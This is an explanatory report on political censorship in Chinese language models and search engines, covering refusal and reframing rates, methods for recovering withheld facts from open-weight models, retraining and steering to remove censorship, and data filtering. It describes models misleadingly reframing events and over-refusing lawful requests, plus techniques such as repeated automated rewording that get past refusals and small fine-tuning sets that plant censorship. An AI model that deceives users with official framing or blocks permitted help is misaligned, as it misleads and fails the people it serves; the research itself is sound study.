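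Other results also suggest that recognition matters. The models gave the official account in 36.5 percent of answers when they received only a subject's name, but in 9.8 percent when they saw an image of the same subject. When the researchers reduced some images to silhouettes, the outline of the 1989 hunger strike still produced official framing in 9 of 54 trials, while the outlines of a cat and a child never did.

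Most of the reframed answers replaced the sensitive subject with a harmless one. One described a column of tanks on Beijing's main avenue as a military parade conveying "grandeur and national pride", and another described a detention facility as a vocational training center. A search for typical refusal phrases found 73 percent of the refusals but less than 5 percent of the reframed answers, so an audit that relies on such phrases will miss nearly all reframing.

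The language of the question mattered about as much as the model's origin. Answers in Chinese advanced the official account 16 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent in English, and the foreign models showed the same pattern at lower rates. Chinese models advanced the official account in 13 percent of answers, compared with 4 percent for foreign models. But the size of that gap depended on which model did the grading, and with only two foreign models in the comparison, it wasn't statistically significant.

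### Which requests the models refuse

Refusals can also show what a model's developer considers dangerous. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, a foreign democracy and an invented country, changing only the place names and the word for the government. The table gives the share of English-language requests that four Chinese and four American models refused.

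| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi gave a practical plan for organizing a petition in a Canadian city. When researchers asked about Chinese cities instead, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

The American models also refused more often when the request concerned China, perhaps because organizing a petition there can put the user in danger. The same risk could explain some of the Chinese models' refusals, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 62 points.

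Chinese models refused 33 percent of requests for help expressing an opinion and 60 percent of requests for help organizing other people. Even when the requests supported the government, the models refused 24 percent of those for expressing an opinion and 54 percent of those for organizing. King, Pan and Roberts found a similar pattern on social media, where censors left much criticism alone but removed posts that could lead to collective action.

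The models are less selective than those censors, refusing 42 percent of requests for criticism of a government that didn't involve organizing anyone. To check whether the models could tell criticism from mobilization, Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them. Three of the four Chinese models completed the task, and together they recognized criticism as non-mobilizing 95 percent of the time. They refused such requests anyway, probably because a developer risks more by allowing too much than by refusing too much.

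Liu and colleagues argue that such broad refusals deprive the ruler of useful information, the drawback of censorship that Lorentzen described. But the state might still learn what people are unhappy about from the companies' records of users' questions.

The models referred users to official channels or gave heavily qualified help, rather than refusing, in 23 percent of their answers to political requests in Chinese, compared with 2 percent in English. An audit that counted only outright refusals would therefore make Chinese models look more helpful in Chinese than they are.

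### Telling censorship from caution and error

Developers everywhere train models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on making weapons, and models often word their refusals similarly whatever the reason. Overall refusal rates are therefore poor evidence of censorship. Liu and colleagues first compared political requests with nonpolitical ones of similar harmfulness. The excess refusal rate for political requests was 18 percentage points higher among Chinese models than among American ones. But randomly reassigning the models' nationalities produced a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time, and the original difference disappeared when GPT-4o and Gemini were left out.

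*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help with influence campaigns. A model may decline to write a claim because the claim is harmful or because it mentions China, so the benchmark compares claims critical of China, taken from mainstream reporting and human rights documents, with harmless ones. For ten of the 19 models, compliance rates for the two kinds of claim differed by less than 10 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83 percent of requests for claims critical of China and 70 percent of requests for harmless ones, so its caution about politics wasn't specific to China.

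Matched questions are the most reliable way to separate political censorship from general caution. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) pairs sensitive Chinese subjects with similar Western ones, such as the Tiananmen killings with the 1970 shooting of student protesters at Kent State University in Ohio. For 29 of 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the Chinese version but not the Western one. That criterion is easy to meet when a study includes several Chinese models. However, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash answered all 64 questions neutrally, so nothing in the wording required a refusal.

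*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects and 100 on American ones. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed markedly from those of a mostly Western group of models on the Chinese subjects but not on the American ones. Answers from a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon didn't differ markedly on either set. Some of the difference may therefore come from DeepSeek's own service, but it remains unclear how much the model itself withholds.

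Error is harder to rule out than caution as an alternative explanation to censorship. In Yang and colleagues' study, 85 percent of all answers contained a mistake or lacked at least one fact that the researchers expected. Foreign models gave such answers slightly more often than Chinese ones, so a missing fact alone is almost no evidence of censorship. Invented or relabeled facts are better evidence. They appeared in 57 percent of the flawed answers that advanced the official account, compared with 13 percent of the other flawed answers.

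Yang and colleagues had three experts grade 200 answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.97 on refusals but only 0.39 on official framing. The two AI graders also missed more than half of the answers that a majority of the experts considered reframed, so the true rates of reframing are probably higher than the published ones.

### Whether reframing works better for a censor

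Yang and colleagues argue that reframing censors more effectively than refusal because it hides that something is missing. A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but someone who doesn't suspect that an answer is incomplete has no reason to try again. In one test by Liu and colleagues, software that reworded refused requests, with up to 64 attempts each, got Chinese models to comply with about three-quarters of them. Those were requests for help with authoritarian political projects, so the rate for plain facts could be different.

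The argument fits Roberts's finding that obstacles work best on people who don't notice them. It is also plausible for the users Pan and Xu worry about most, who come to a chatbot for basic background. A student who has never heard of Liu Xiaobo won't recognize a false answer about him, while a politically informed person will, and may only be asking to test the system.

ChatGLM sometimes refused by saying that, as an AI assistant, it could only provide objective information. Users could easily mistake this for a technical limit rather than censorship, especially since chatbots decline many requests that have nothing to do with politics.

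The evidence that people notice or distrust reframed answers is indirect. Neither Yang and colleagues nor *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* measured how such answers affect ordinary readers, and the experts' disagreement suggests that subtle cases would be hard to spot. Many cases are more obvious, such as DeepSeek's replies to Reporters Without Borders about the lead-poisoning scandal, which included a declaration of firm belief in the leadership of the Party and the government.

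Such language may be getting more common. The share of Qwen's reframed answers that openly endorsed the government rose from 47 percent in the oldest generation to 75 percent in the newest. People in China encounter official phrases every day and can presumably recognize them in a chatbot's answer. This weakens the claim that the newer form of censorship is invisible, though people may still believe the phrases they recognize.

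A simple calculation suggests that concealment may not be the main benefit to the censor of reframing a forbidden event rather than refusing to discuss it. Suppose 1,000 people ask about the event, and 50 of them have a VPN and would check a foreign source after a refusal. If the model reframes the event instead, and only a fifth of those 50 become suspicious and check, 10 people learn the truth and reframing has kept it from the other 40. Even 40 is probably an overestimate, because VPN users tend to be more interested in politics and so more likely to notice the reframing.

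Reframing could affect the other 950 more, since they wouldn't have looked further either way. They learn nothing from a refusal, but they may believe the official account if the chatbot gives it to them. If they do, reframing works mainly as propaganda, and its value to the state depends on how much people trust the chatbot. People who saw the event themselves will know the answer is false, and may then doubt what the chatbot tells them about other subjects.

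Reframing also reveals more than refusing to answer. An answer that describes "vocational training centers" in Xinjiang confirms that the facilities exist, and a denial that police beat protesters reveals the accusation. Reframing takes more preparation, too, because each subject needs its own official account. State media have already published plenty of text about old disputes, such as Taiwan's status, for a model to learn from. A protest that began this morning may not have an official account yet, so a refusal is safer for the company.

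## Recovering withheld facts from open-weight models

Many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters and run them on their own hardware. The download includes the refusals and official phrases the model learned in post-training, which are part of the parameters, but not the filters and search controls, which are separate programs on the company's servers. But the owner of a private copy can ask it the same question a thousand times without leaving a record tied to a phone number, and can alter the parameters.

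How much downloading a model helps depends on whether the developer put the censorship in the model itself or in the online service. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, 10,030 questions about sensitive Chinese subjects. It clearly refused only 13, although it was much stricter on Alibaba's website. By contrast, even the downloadable version of DeepSeek-R1 censored its answers.

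### Suppressed facts and missing facts

Post-training changes which answers a model is likely to give but usually leaves the facts from pre-training in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research that describes the result as a wrapper around abilities that remain and can be revived with a little further training. If a model never learned a fact, no method of questioning can recover it, and someone has to supply it from outside.

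One way to tell these cases apart is to compare the probability a model assigns to a true statement with the probabilities it assigns to false ones, without having it write an answer. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) assembled 31 facts for this purpose. A model with eight billion parameters strongly favored the statement that the Chinese government had sent troops against civilian protesters in 1989 over three false versions, one of which called the gathering a patriotic celebration, so it had evidently learned that fact. But it ranked a true statement about how China censors the subject below false ones, such as a claim that Chinese schools teach it openly. The model may have learned to avoid the true statement, or it may have seen too little text that supported it.

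If a model usually gives a false account of an event but sometimes gets the names and dates right, the information must be somewhere in its parameters.

### Censorship inside DeepSeek-R1

To study R1, Naseh and colleagues collected questions from Reddit and Twitter and had a language model write others, based on subjects that Chinese censors had removed from the web. They discarded questions that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, then kept the 10,030 that R1 censored. Because R1 censored every question in the set, it can be used to study how R1 censors but not how often. In 97 percent of cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favorable to China. Only 3 percent were outright refusals.

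To compare subjects more fairly, the researchers wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 subjects. R1 censored every question on 66 subjects and more than 90 percent of the questions on another 20. The lowest censorship rate was two-thirds, for questions about the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign of 1958.

The censorship also varied by language and task. When the researchers translated the 10,030 English questions, R1 censored nearly all of them in Chinese but only 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi. It also summarized and translated articles on the same subjects without any sign of censorship. DeepSeek's training seems to have made R1 censor certain questions in certain languages while leaving most of its other abilities on those subjects intact.

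A few examples can teach a model to censor. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples, and the small Qwen model they trained on the mixture then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores in mathematics and science barely fell. But the censorship spread to other Chinese subjects that the examples hadn't mentioned, a form of overblocking.

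It is less clear how well such training carries over when one model learns from another. DeepSeek also released six smaller models trained on R1's answers, and Naseh and colleagues found that these censored at most 0.3 percent of the same questions. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested one of the six and found that it refused requests on many subjects sensitive to the Communist Party. The two studies used different questions, which may explain the disagreement.

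R1's own censorship was easy to bypass. Naseh and colleagues got R1 to answer 98 percent of the questions in full without changing its parameters. A full answer can still be false, so this figure overstates how many facts they recovered.

### How much the censored models know

In March 2026, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues published *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, which tested ways to recover facts that Chinese language models withhold. They mainly wanted to make any language model honest. Researchers in this field usually have to train a model to conceal something before they can test ways of getting it out, but Chinese models already conceal facts.

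The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, Tibet and Xi Jinping. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and the researchers kept the 100 it answered least accurately. They used ten of these to adjust their methods and the other 90 for the test.

To establish the facts, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini answer every question 20 times. They kept a claim if it appeared in at least three answers and Google's Gemini 3 Flash confirmed it, which gave them more than 1,500 facts. Gemini also graded the Chinese models' answers. The study therefore treats a claim as true when two American models agree on it. This test is probably reliable for famous events but less so for disputed matters such as the number of dead. The researchers also chose questions that drew false answers, so the Chinese models look worse here than they would on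 a typical set of sensitive questions.

The table shows results for the two smaller models, both from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. "Facts" is the average share of the known facts that a single answer contained, and "false" is the share of answers that contradicted at least one of them.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: facts | Qwen3-32B: false | Qwen3-VL-8B: facts | Qwen3-VL-8B: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 44.9% | 36.6% | 14.1% | 45.4% |
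| Instruction to be truthful | 57.2% | 35.2% | 17.3% | 36.2% |
| Examples of truthful answers | 72.3% | 20.7% | 33.7% | 48.4% |
| Bypassing the chat format | 53.5% | 16.9% | 29.2% | 29.4% |
| Further training on honesty | 55.4% | 32.9% | 52.3% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, for comparison | 82.0% | 3.9% | 82.0% | 3.9% |

No method eliminated false claims, and methods that recovered more facts didn't always reduce them. Examples of truthful answers more than doubled the number of facts the smaller model gave, but also slightly increased the share of its answers that contained a false claim. Instructing the models to be truthful was the weakest method overall, and it raised the smaller model's refusal rate from 18 to 35 percent.

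The examples and the training material were unrelated to the censored subjects, so the recovered facts must have been in the models already. Some of the methods may work by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty. Even training on ordinary chat made the answers more truthful, which suggests that the censorship is easy to weaken.

The researchers also tried two of the methods on larger models from three companies. The next table pools ten answers to each question and shows, for each model, the method that recovered the most facts. A fact counts as recovered if more answers stated it than contradicted it, and as false if more contradicted it.

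| Model | Recovered, ordinary question | False, ordinary question | Recovered, best method | False, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.5% | 43.8% | 73.2% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8% | 22.2% | 85.9% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 26.1% | 24.8% | 92.0% | 3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 30.8% | 91.7% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 32.2% | 80.5% | 7.2% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored almost as high on these subjects as GPT-4.1-mini, which reached 97.8 percent. Any vetting DeepSeek did before training had not removed this material.

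That conclusion applies only to famous subjects. The researchers asked for the best-known aspects of each and listed a fact only if an American model repeatedly produced it. A protest in a small city that censors erased within a day wouldn't have qualified, and a Chinese model may well contain no information about it.

#### Asking again

Repeating a question recovers far fewer facts than the formula for independent attempts predicts. An ordinary answer from DeepSeek-R1 contained 14.8 percent of the facts. If each fact had that chance of appearing in each answer, ten answers would recover about 80 percent of them (1 − 0.852^10). Ten answers actually recovered only 26 percent, and 49 percent of the facts never came up, even to be contradicted. The model included some facts readily and omitted others almost every time, although a different method recovered most of the omitted ones.

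#### Telling true answers from false ones

Someone who doesn't already know the facts also has to decide what to believe. In ten ordinary answers, the smallest model misstated 62 percent of the facts that came up. Further training reduced this to 22 percent, which is still too high for someone trying to learn history. With the best method on DeepSeek-R1, the error rate was about 4 percent.

The models can help detect their own untruthful answers. When the researchers had Qwen3-32B grade its earlier answers, it flagged 81 percent of the untruthful ones and 8 percent of the truthful ones. If half of all answers were untruthful, about 17 percent of the answers it didn't flag would be untruthful. The study left out ambiguous answers, so the check would probably do worse in practice. The check's accuracy also depends on how a user asks for it. When the researchers asked the smaller model directly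 whether its last answer contained errors or bias, it answered yes more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

### Retraining a model to answer

A more lasting approach is to remove the censorship from the model's parameters and publish the result. Perplexity, an American AI search company, did this with R1 in February 2025 and called its version R1 1776. According to the company's account, *r1 1776*, human experts identified about 300 subjects that China censors. Perplexity then gathered 40,000 questions on them in several languages from users who had agreed to let it train on their data.

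*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a news summary, reports that the original model censored its answers to about 85 percent of the sensitive questions in Perplexity's test, while the retrained model censored none. General ability hardly changed, with the score on a set of hard mathematics problems falling from 80.96 to 79.8 percent and scores on three other tests differing by a few tenths of a point.

The expense included collecting answers as well as computing power. Perplexity describes factual answers with sound reasoning as one of the hardest things to collect. Just checking 40,000 answers at three minutes each would take one person 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1* notes that the company didn't disclose its exact sources for the answers, so outsiders can't judge the answers' quality.

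The retraining may have made R1 less accurate. Naseh and colleagues had two OpenAI models compare R1 1776's answers to 600 sensitive questions with the answers they had recovered from the original R1. The two models rated the original's answers as more accurate 58 percent and 62.5 percent of the time. R1 1776 falsely described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and as a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy. Training on thousands of confident answers may also teach a model to sound confident on subjects it has learned little about. The comparison did not measure how many of either model's claims were true.

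Compressing a model can also undo the removal of its censorship. People often compress a model by storing each parameter with fewer bits, so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Rager and colleagues found that a smaller version of R1 1776 answered questions about Tiananmen before compression but refused them afterward. Perplexity had been running the compressed version in its own service for developers, and fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. People with ordinary computers are the most likely to use compressed models, so a test of the uncompressed version could give them false confidence.

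In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) removed a Qwen model's political refusals without retraining it, by adjusting its internal activity as it ran. This largely preserved its refusals of harmful requests and its general ability.

### Removing facts before training

All of these methods rely on facts that the model learned, so a censor who wanted lasting control would have to remove those facts from the training data. The best evidence that this can work comes from *Deep Ignorance*, which tested the approach on dangerous biology rather than politics. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to release open-weight models that nobody could turn into advisers on biological weapons.

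The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. Some were trained on the full data and others on filtered data. To filter the data, the researchers first ran a keyword search, which cleared more than 91 percent of the documents and flagged the rest. In the stricter version, they removed all the flagged documents. In the milder one, they used a small classifier to review some of the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

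The filtered models had far less knowledge of the dangerous subjects but performed as well as the others on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about these subjects. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. Further training on even ordinary Wikipedia text weakened those safeguards, but it restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge.

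The protection failed when the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, and the models answered well. Adding a post-training safeguard stopped this, but no combination of defenses held when the researchers both trained the models further and supplied such a passage.

#### Would it work for politics?

Filtering would hide political facts less effectively than biological ones, because the missing text is much easier to find. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting good material to be the main obstacle for an attacker, and cite a cost of more than $200,000 for creating the biology dataset and its companion tests. A person who wants to teach a model about June 1989 can use a foreign encyclopedia. Anyone who has the encyclopedia can also read it directly, so filtering would mainly affect people who have the model but no such source.

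Filtering out politically censored facts would also be harder than filtering out specialized biology, which appears in a fairly small literature. The 1989 killings come up in news reports, memoirs, film reviews and travel guides in dozens of languages. The strict filter removed 8.4 percent of documents in the main stage of training to hide one branch of biology. A filter wide enough for all the subjects that China censors might leave a model without knowledge of much of the country's recent history. China's approval standard requires much less filtering, since its pass marks would allow millions of flagged documents in a large training set.

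O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a few documents, but not for general attitudes such as rudeness. By that reasoning, a developer might be able to remove the name of an imprisoned lawyer but not the idea that governments imprison critics.

An alternative to filtering is to flood the training data with false accounts. The researchers tried something similar by training models on doctored biology papers, but it worked no better than filtering alone. They suspect the fake papers were too inconsistent to teach the models a coherent set of false beliefs. State media repeat the same account for decades, so this result is weak evidence about how propaganda would affect a model.

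Removing facts about an event from a model's training data can also make censorship harder. The regulator requires chatbots to refuse certain questions, and a model that has no information about an event can't recognize a question about it as forbidden. It might summarize a foreign article about the event that a user pasted in, or invent an answer to a direct question. Leaving the facts in and training the model to avoid them makes censorship more effective on the company's own service, but lets anyone who downloads the model recover them.

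### Who would go to the trouble

Extracting withheld facts from a model makes little sense for an individual in China. They would have to suspect that an answer was incomplete, find a copy of the model, learn how to run it and work out which of its claims were true. A subscription that bypasses the Great Firewall costs about $3 a month and gives access to sources that people have already checked.

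Hardware is an obstacle to running the best models. At one byte per parameter, the full R1 needs 671 gigabytes, far more memory than a home computer has. A model with eight billion parameters needs eight gigabytes and runs on a single graphics card, but the small model was the least reliable in the honesty study.

The legal risk is hard to estimate. The Interim Measures don't cover someone who experiments with a model in private, but the ordinary rules on illegal content apply to any text they publish, whether a person or a model wrote it.

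Removing a model's censorship takes less work per user if one person does it and shares the result. Suppose that it takes a skilled person 40 hours to remove the censorship from a small model and ten minutes to pass on a copy. With 1,000 recipients, the work averages about 12 minutes per recipient. The censor's opponents can then spread a fixed amount of work over many users, just as the company does with post-training.

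On a larger scale, Perplexity's retrained model R1 1776 was downloaded 57,030 times in a single month, according to its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The page also listed 11 models that other people had built from R1 1776. Perplexity hasn't published what the retraining cost. If it was $500,000, spread over that month's downloads, it would come to about $9 each. The cost per user could be lower still, because one download can serve all of a company's customers.

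Unlike a banned article, a model file can answer thousands of questions. It works offline without sending data to anyone, and a small one fits on a memory stick. But people in China who share it publicly face the same censorship as people who share an article. Platforms can delete the links, and the authorities can punish whoever posted them. People can still give each other copies in person, although Chen and Yang's study of students suggests that many recipients wouldn't bother to open them.

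The main beneficiaries are therefore probably outside China. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* warns that products built on DeepSeek's parameters can inherit its censorship without their users knowing. A foreign company can switch to an uncensored version or make its own if it knows about the problem. Otherwise, it will pass on the official account to customers who could have looked up the facts freely.

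### Why China allows open release

The Chinese government could require developers to keep their models' parameters secret, which would stop people from extracting facts from new models. So far it has encouraged developers to publish them. In July 2026, Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026) warns in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* against treating this as settled policy, because the same speech also called for "security and controllability". Webster thinks the government wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them.

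Open release has commercial benefits. Developers and research institutions around the world now depend on cheap Chinese models they can adapt, as The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) points out. Closed American models face competition they might not otherwise have.

Chinese officials have begun to consider limits on foreign access to AI models, but the reported reasons have little to do with censorship. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) describes meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI company Z.ai about restricting the most advanced models to protect national security and keep control of the technology. In *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, Shen (2026) reports warnings from policy analysts that the rules could soon change as Chinese models catch up with the strongest American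 ones. By October the government had not stopped open releases, but it had shown that it could by proposing new export controls on AI.

None of these accounts describes officials worrying that a downloaded model might reveal what happened in 1989, and there are plausible reasons for them not to worry. Most people in China use chatbots through apps, where the company's filters still apply, and those who can run and alter a model can probably get past the Great Firewall anyway. Foreigners can already read about Tiananmen. The government hasn't explained its reasoning in public, but its actions suggest that it considers the risk of a few more people learning a forbidden fact small compared with the benefit of having the world build on Chinese technology.

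Ending open release now would do little to protect past secrets, because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. It would do more to protect future ones. A model released in 2026 can't contain information about a protest in 2028, and if later models stayed on company servers, people could question them only through the companies' filters.

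## From Baidu search to chatbot answers

Most people in China will use a chatbot app for questions they once typed into a search engine, and few will ever download a model and alter it. Chinese search was already heavily censored, so even a censored chatbot can make more facts discoverable if it blocks less than Baidu does or makes uncensored information easier to find.

### How Chinese search engines censor

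The most detailed study of that censorship is *Missing Links* (2023), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. It examined eight platforms that people in China search: the web search engines Baidu, Sogou and Microsoft's Bing, the video sites Douyin and Bilibili, the microblog Weibo, the shopping site Jingdong, and Baidu's question-and-answer site. All except Bing are Chinese.

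An empty results page doesn't prove censorship, because the search engine may simply have found no matching pages. The researchers therefore wrote searches that should always return results. On Baidu, they searched for pages on Chinese commercial sites that did *not* contain a particular name. Many such pages exist, so if Baidu returned nothing, the name must have triggered a censorship rule. Baidu's filter apparently blocked searches containing forbidden words even when the search excluded those words. Bing's filter ignored excluded words, so there the researchers searched for pages containing either the name or the word "microsoft".

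When a piece of text triggered censorship, their software removed parts of it and searched again until only the words responsible were left. It repeated the process twice, an hour apart, to rule out glitches.

The researchers tested 505,903 keywords from censorship lists that they and others had already found in Chinese products. On the seven platforms that tolerated the testing, they found 60,774 combinations of words that triggered a rule. The true number must be higher, since this method misses rules about anything that wasn't on the older lists. A second test, which used newly published news articles, found another 1,493 combinations on Baidu and 4,438 on Sogou in three months. Some were clearly recent. Baidu returned nothing for a search combining "arrest warrant", "Putin" and "Xi Jinping", a rule that makes sense only after March 2023, when the International Criminal Court issued a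 warrant for Vladimir Putin and Xi visited him days later.

### No results, or only approved sources

A search engine can censor a search by returning no results, which Citizen Lab calls hard censorship, or by returning results only from a list of approved sources, which Citizen Lab calls soft censorship. To detect soft censorship, the researchers limited their searches to microsoft.com, a popular site that was unlikely to be on any Chinese list of approved sources. If a search that should have found pages there returned none, the search engine was using such a list.

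They tried this with the names of 18,863 well-known people from Wikipedia. At least one platform censored 1,054 of them, or about one in 18. The table shows the results for the three web search engines and the number of sites on their approved lists. Baidu and Sogou use different lists for different searches.

| Search engine | Names censored | Names with no results at all | Sites on each approved list |
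|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 219 | 2 | 70; 301 |
| Bing | 189 | 0 | 92 |
| Sogou | 282 | 2 | 13; 24; 59; 67 |

The web search engines almost never returned an empty page for a name. The two exceptions, on both Baidu and Sogou, were Xi Jinping's daughter and an outspoken mixed martial artist. Citizen Lab suggests that soft censorship benefits the state and the company, though not the user, because the state's control is less obvious and the company keeps customers who might have tried another platform after seeing no results.

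Most of the approved sites are news outlets that the state owns or licenses, such as Xinhua and the *People's Daily*, and nearly all the rest belong to the government or the Party. The lists may be longer than the table suggests, because the researchers tested only 326 sites. They expected the most sensitive names to have the shortest lists but found no such pattern.

Rules that match strings of characters also block unrelated terms by accident. Weibo restricted results for the Polish violinist Henryk Wieniawski because his name in Chinese contains the characters for "Winnie", and people mock Xi by comparing him to Winnie the Pooh. It also censored the English word "potato", which contains "pot".

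#### Baidu against Bing

Microsoft's Bing was no freer than Baidu. Baidu had 559 soft-censorship rules containing the character for Xi's surname, many of them aimed at puns and insults, while Bing had a single rule covering every search that contained the character. The character also appears in the ordinary Chinese word for "study", so the rule, applied literally, would restrict a search for study tips. It may not always have applied this broadly, since Citizen Lab found that neighboring characters sometimes stopped Bing's rules from taking effect.

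One broad rule can censor more than hundreds of narrow ones, so the researchers estimated each rule's reach by counting the web pages that contained its keywords. By this measure, Bing's censorship of politics and religion was broader than Baidu's, while Baidu censored more pornography, illegal goods and other crime. The measure counts pages rather than searches, so it doesn't show how often either company's users triggered a rule. Microsoft told Fox News that it was looking into the findings but hadn't fully analyzed them.

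These results are from 2022 and 2023, and the lists have certainly changed since then, but the method was the same in late 2023. Knockel and Dirks again found both empty results and approved-source lists in searches about former premier Li Keqiang (*Chinese censorship following the death of Li Keqiang*, 2023).

### How many people have switched

China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, or 42.8 percent of the population, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). The figures come from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which compiles the country's official internet statistics. A year earlier, the total was about 249 million.

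Most of that growth came in the first half of the year. Newsgd's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* reports that CNNIC counted 266 million more users in June 2025 than in December 2024. The second half of the year added only 87 million. Three-quarters of users in June were under 40. At the end of the year, more than 500 million people in China were online but didn't use generative AI, and for them the censorship of search engines and social media still matters more than the censorship of chatbot answers.

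A count of users doesn't show how many searches people have stopped making. China Daily (2025) lists "intelligent search" among the main uses that CNNIC found, alongside creating content, office work and smart devices. Only intelligent search clearly competes with Baidu. When people use a chatbot to draft a work report or plan a lesson, they are giving it a task that a search engine never did for them. If Baidu's share of web searches fell, chatbots wouldn't necessarily be the cause, because people also search inside Douyin, Weibo and shopping apps. Baidu also runs its own chatbot, so some people who switch from search to chatbots still use Baidu.

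*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people also bring political subjects to AI mostly for practical help, though its data isn't specific to China. Looking for information, writing and working through documents made up 89.5 percent of users' political messages, and the subjects included taxes, courts and public services as well as parties and wars. Much of this use adds to search instead of replacing it, and it can lead people to political facts they weren't looking for. Someone who asks for help with a complaint about a local official might learn that other people have made the same complaint, though a Chinese model may just direct them to the official channel.

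### Why chatbots could hide more

A page of links can reveal that it has been censored. After Xi had a heated public exchange in 2022 with Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, the journalist Wenhao Ma searched Weibo for Trudeau's name. According to Citizen Lab, Ma noticed that the results seemed to come only from officially verified accounts and realized that Weibo was censoring the name. A chatbot would have combined the posts from those accounts into a few paragraphs, where the pattern would be much harder to see.

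Chatbots also leave out most of what is in their sources. Zhen and colleagues found that only 8.3 percent of the brands mentioned in the pages Chinese chatbots cited appeared in the chatbots' answers. A brand had an 18.5 percent chance of appearing in the answer if it was in the first cited page and a 2.4 percent chance if it was in a page after the twelfth. Brands mentioned in several of the pages were more likely to appear, even compared with brands that were equally common overall.

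A chatbot recommending a projector has good reason to name only a few brands. But if chatbots treat political facts the same way, they will tend to leave out the ones that censors have made rare. Suppose a search returns ten pages about a factory fire. Nine repeat the official death toll, and the one ranked eighth gives a higher figure. A patient reader can still find that page. A chatbot may read all ten and report the figure that nine of them agree on, even if no filter blocks the other. Going with the majority is a sensible way to handle most disagreements between sources, but it works badly when a government has made most of the sources agree.

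Users could check a chatbot's sources, but they have less reason to because they get an answer before opening any page. The sources may not help much, either. Zhen and colleagues found that the average answer on DeepSeek and Tencent's Yuanbao listed 10.5 sources but referred to only about seven of them in the text. About 13 percent of the brands in the chatbots' answers didn't appear on any cited page. Zhen and colleagues also cite a 2023 audit of four other AI search engines by Nelson Liu and colleagues, which found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences.

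Competition between companies may not correct these omissions. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that the methods developers use to make models safe also work for censorship, and they recommend competition among models as one defense. China has hundreds of approved chatbots, but they all have to satisfy the same regulator. In September 2026, that regulator said the companies behind Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training material and answers, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The regulator's stated targets were mainly fakes, vulgarity and harm to minors, but a company can use the same review system to screen political content.

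### Why chatbots could reveal more

People usually need to know a censored event's name to find it with a search engine, and the name is the first thing a censor adds to the blocklist. A chatbot can work from a description, so someone who has heard only of trouble in a Sichuan city over a bullied teenager can ask about it in those words, and may get past a keyword filter without meaning to.

People can get around keyword rules on search platforms too, but they have to know a trick. Citizen Lab found that putting underscores between the characters of a forbidden word bypassed Weibo's search filter. Hardly anyone would think of that while looking up the news, whereas chatbot users normally describe things in their own words.

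Chatbots also reduce the work of understanding a page after finding it. They can summarize a long court judgment, explain who the people in it are and translate a report from English. In tests outside the mainland, some Chinese services drew on foreign sites that the Great Firewall blocks. A search engine limited to an approved list of sites would show none of those pages.

Chatbots are also less consistent than search engines. A search that Baidu restricts will normally be restricted again a minute later, while a chatbot's output filter often blocks an answer in one run and lets it through in the next. Zhen and colleagues found that Qwen's app and website cited no pages in common for 64 percent of questions. Different pages may still contain the same official account, but more varied sources make it harder for a company to be sure that a fact has disappeared from all of them.

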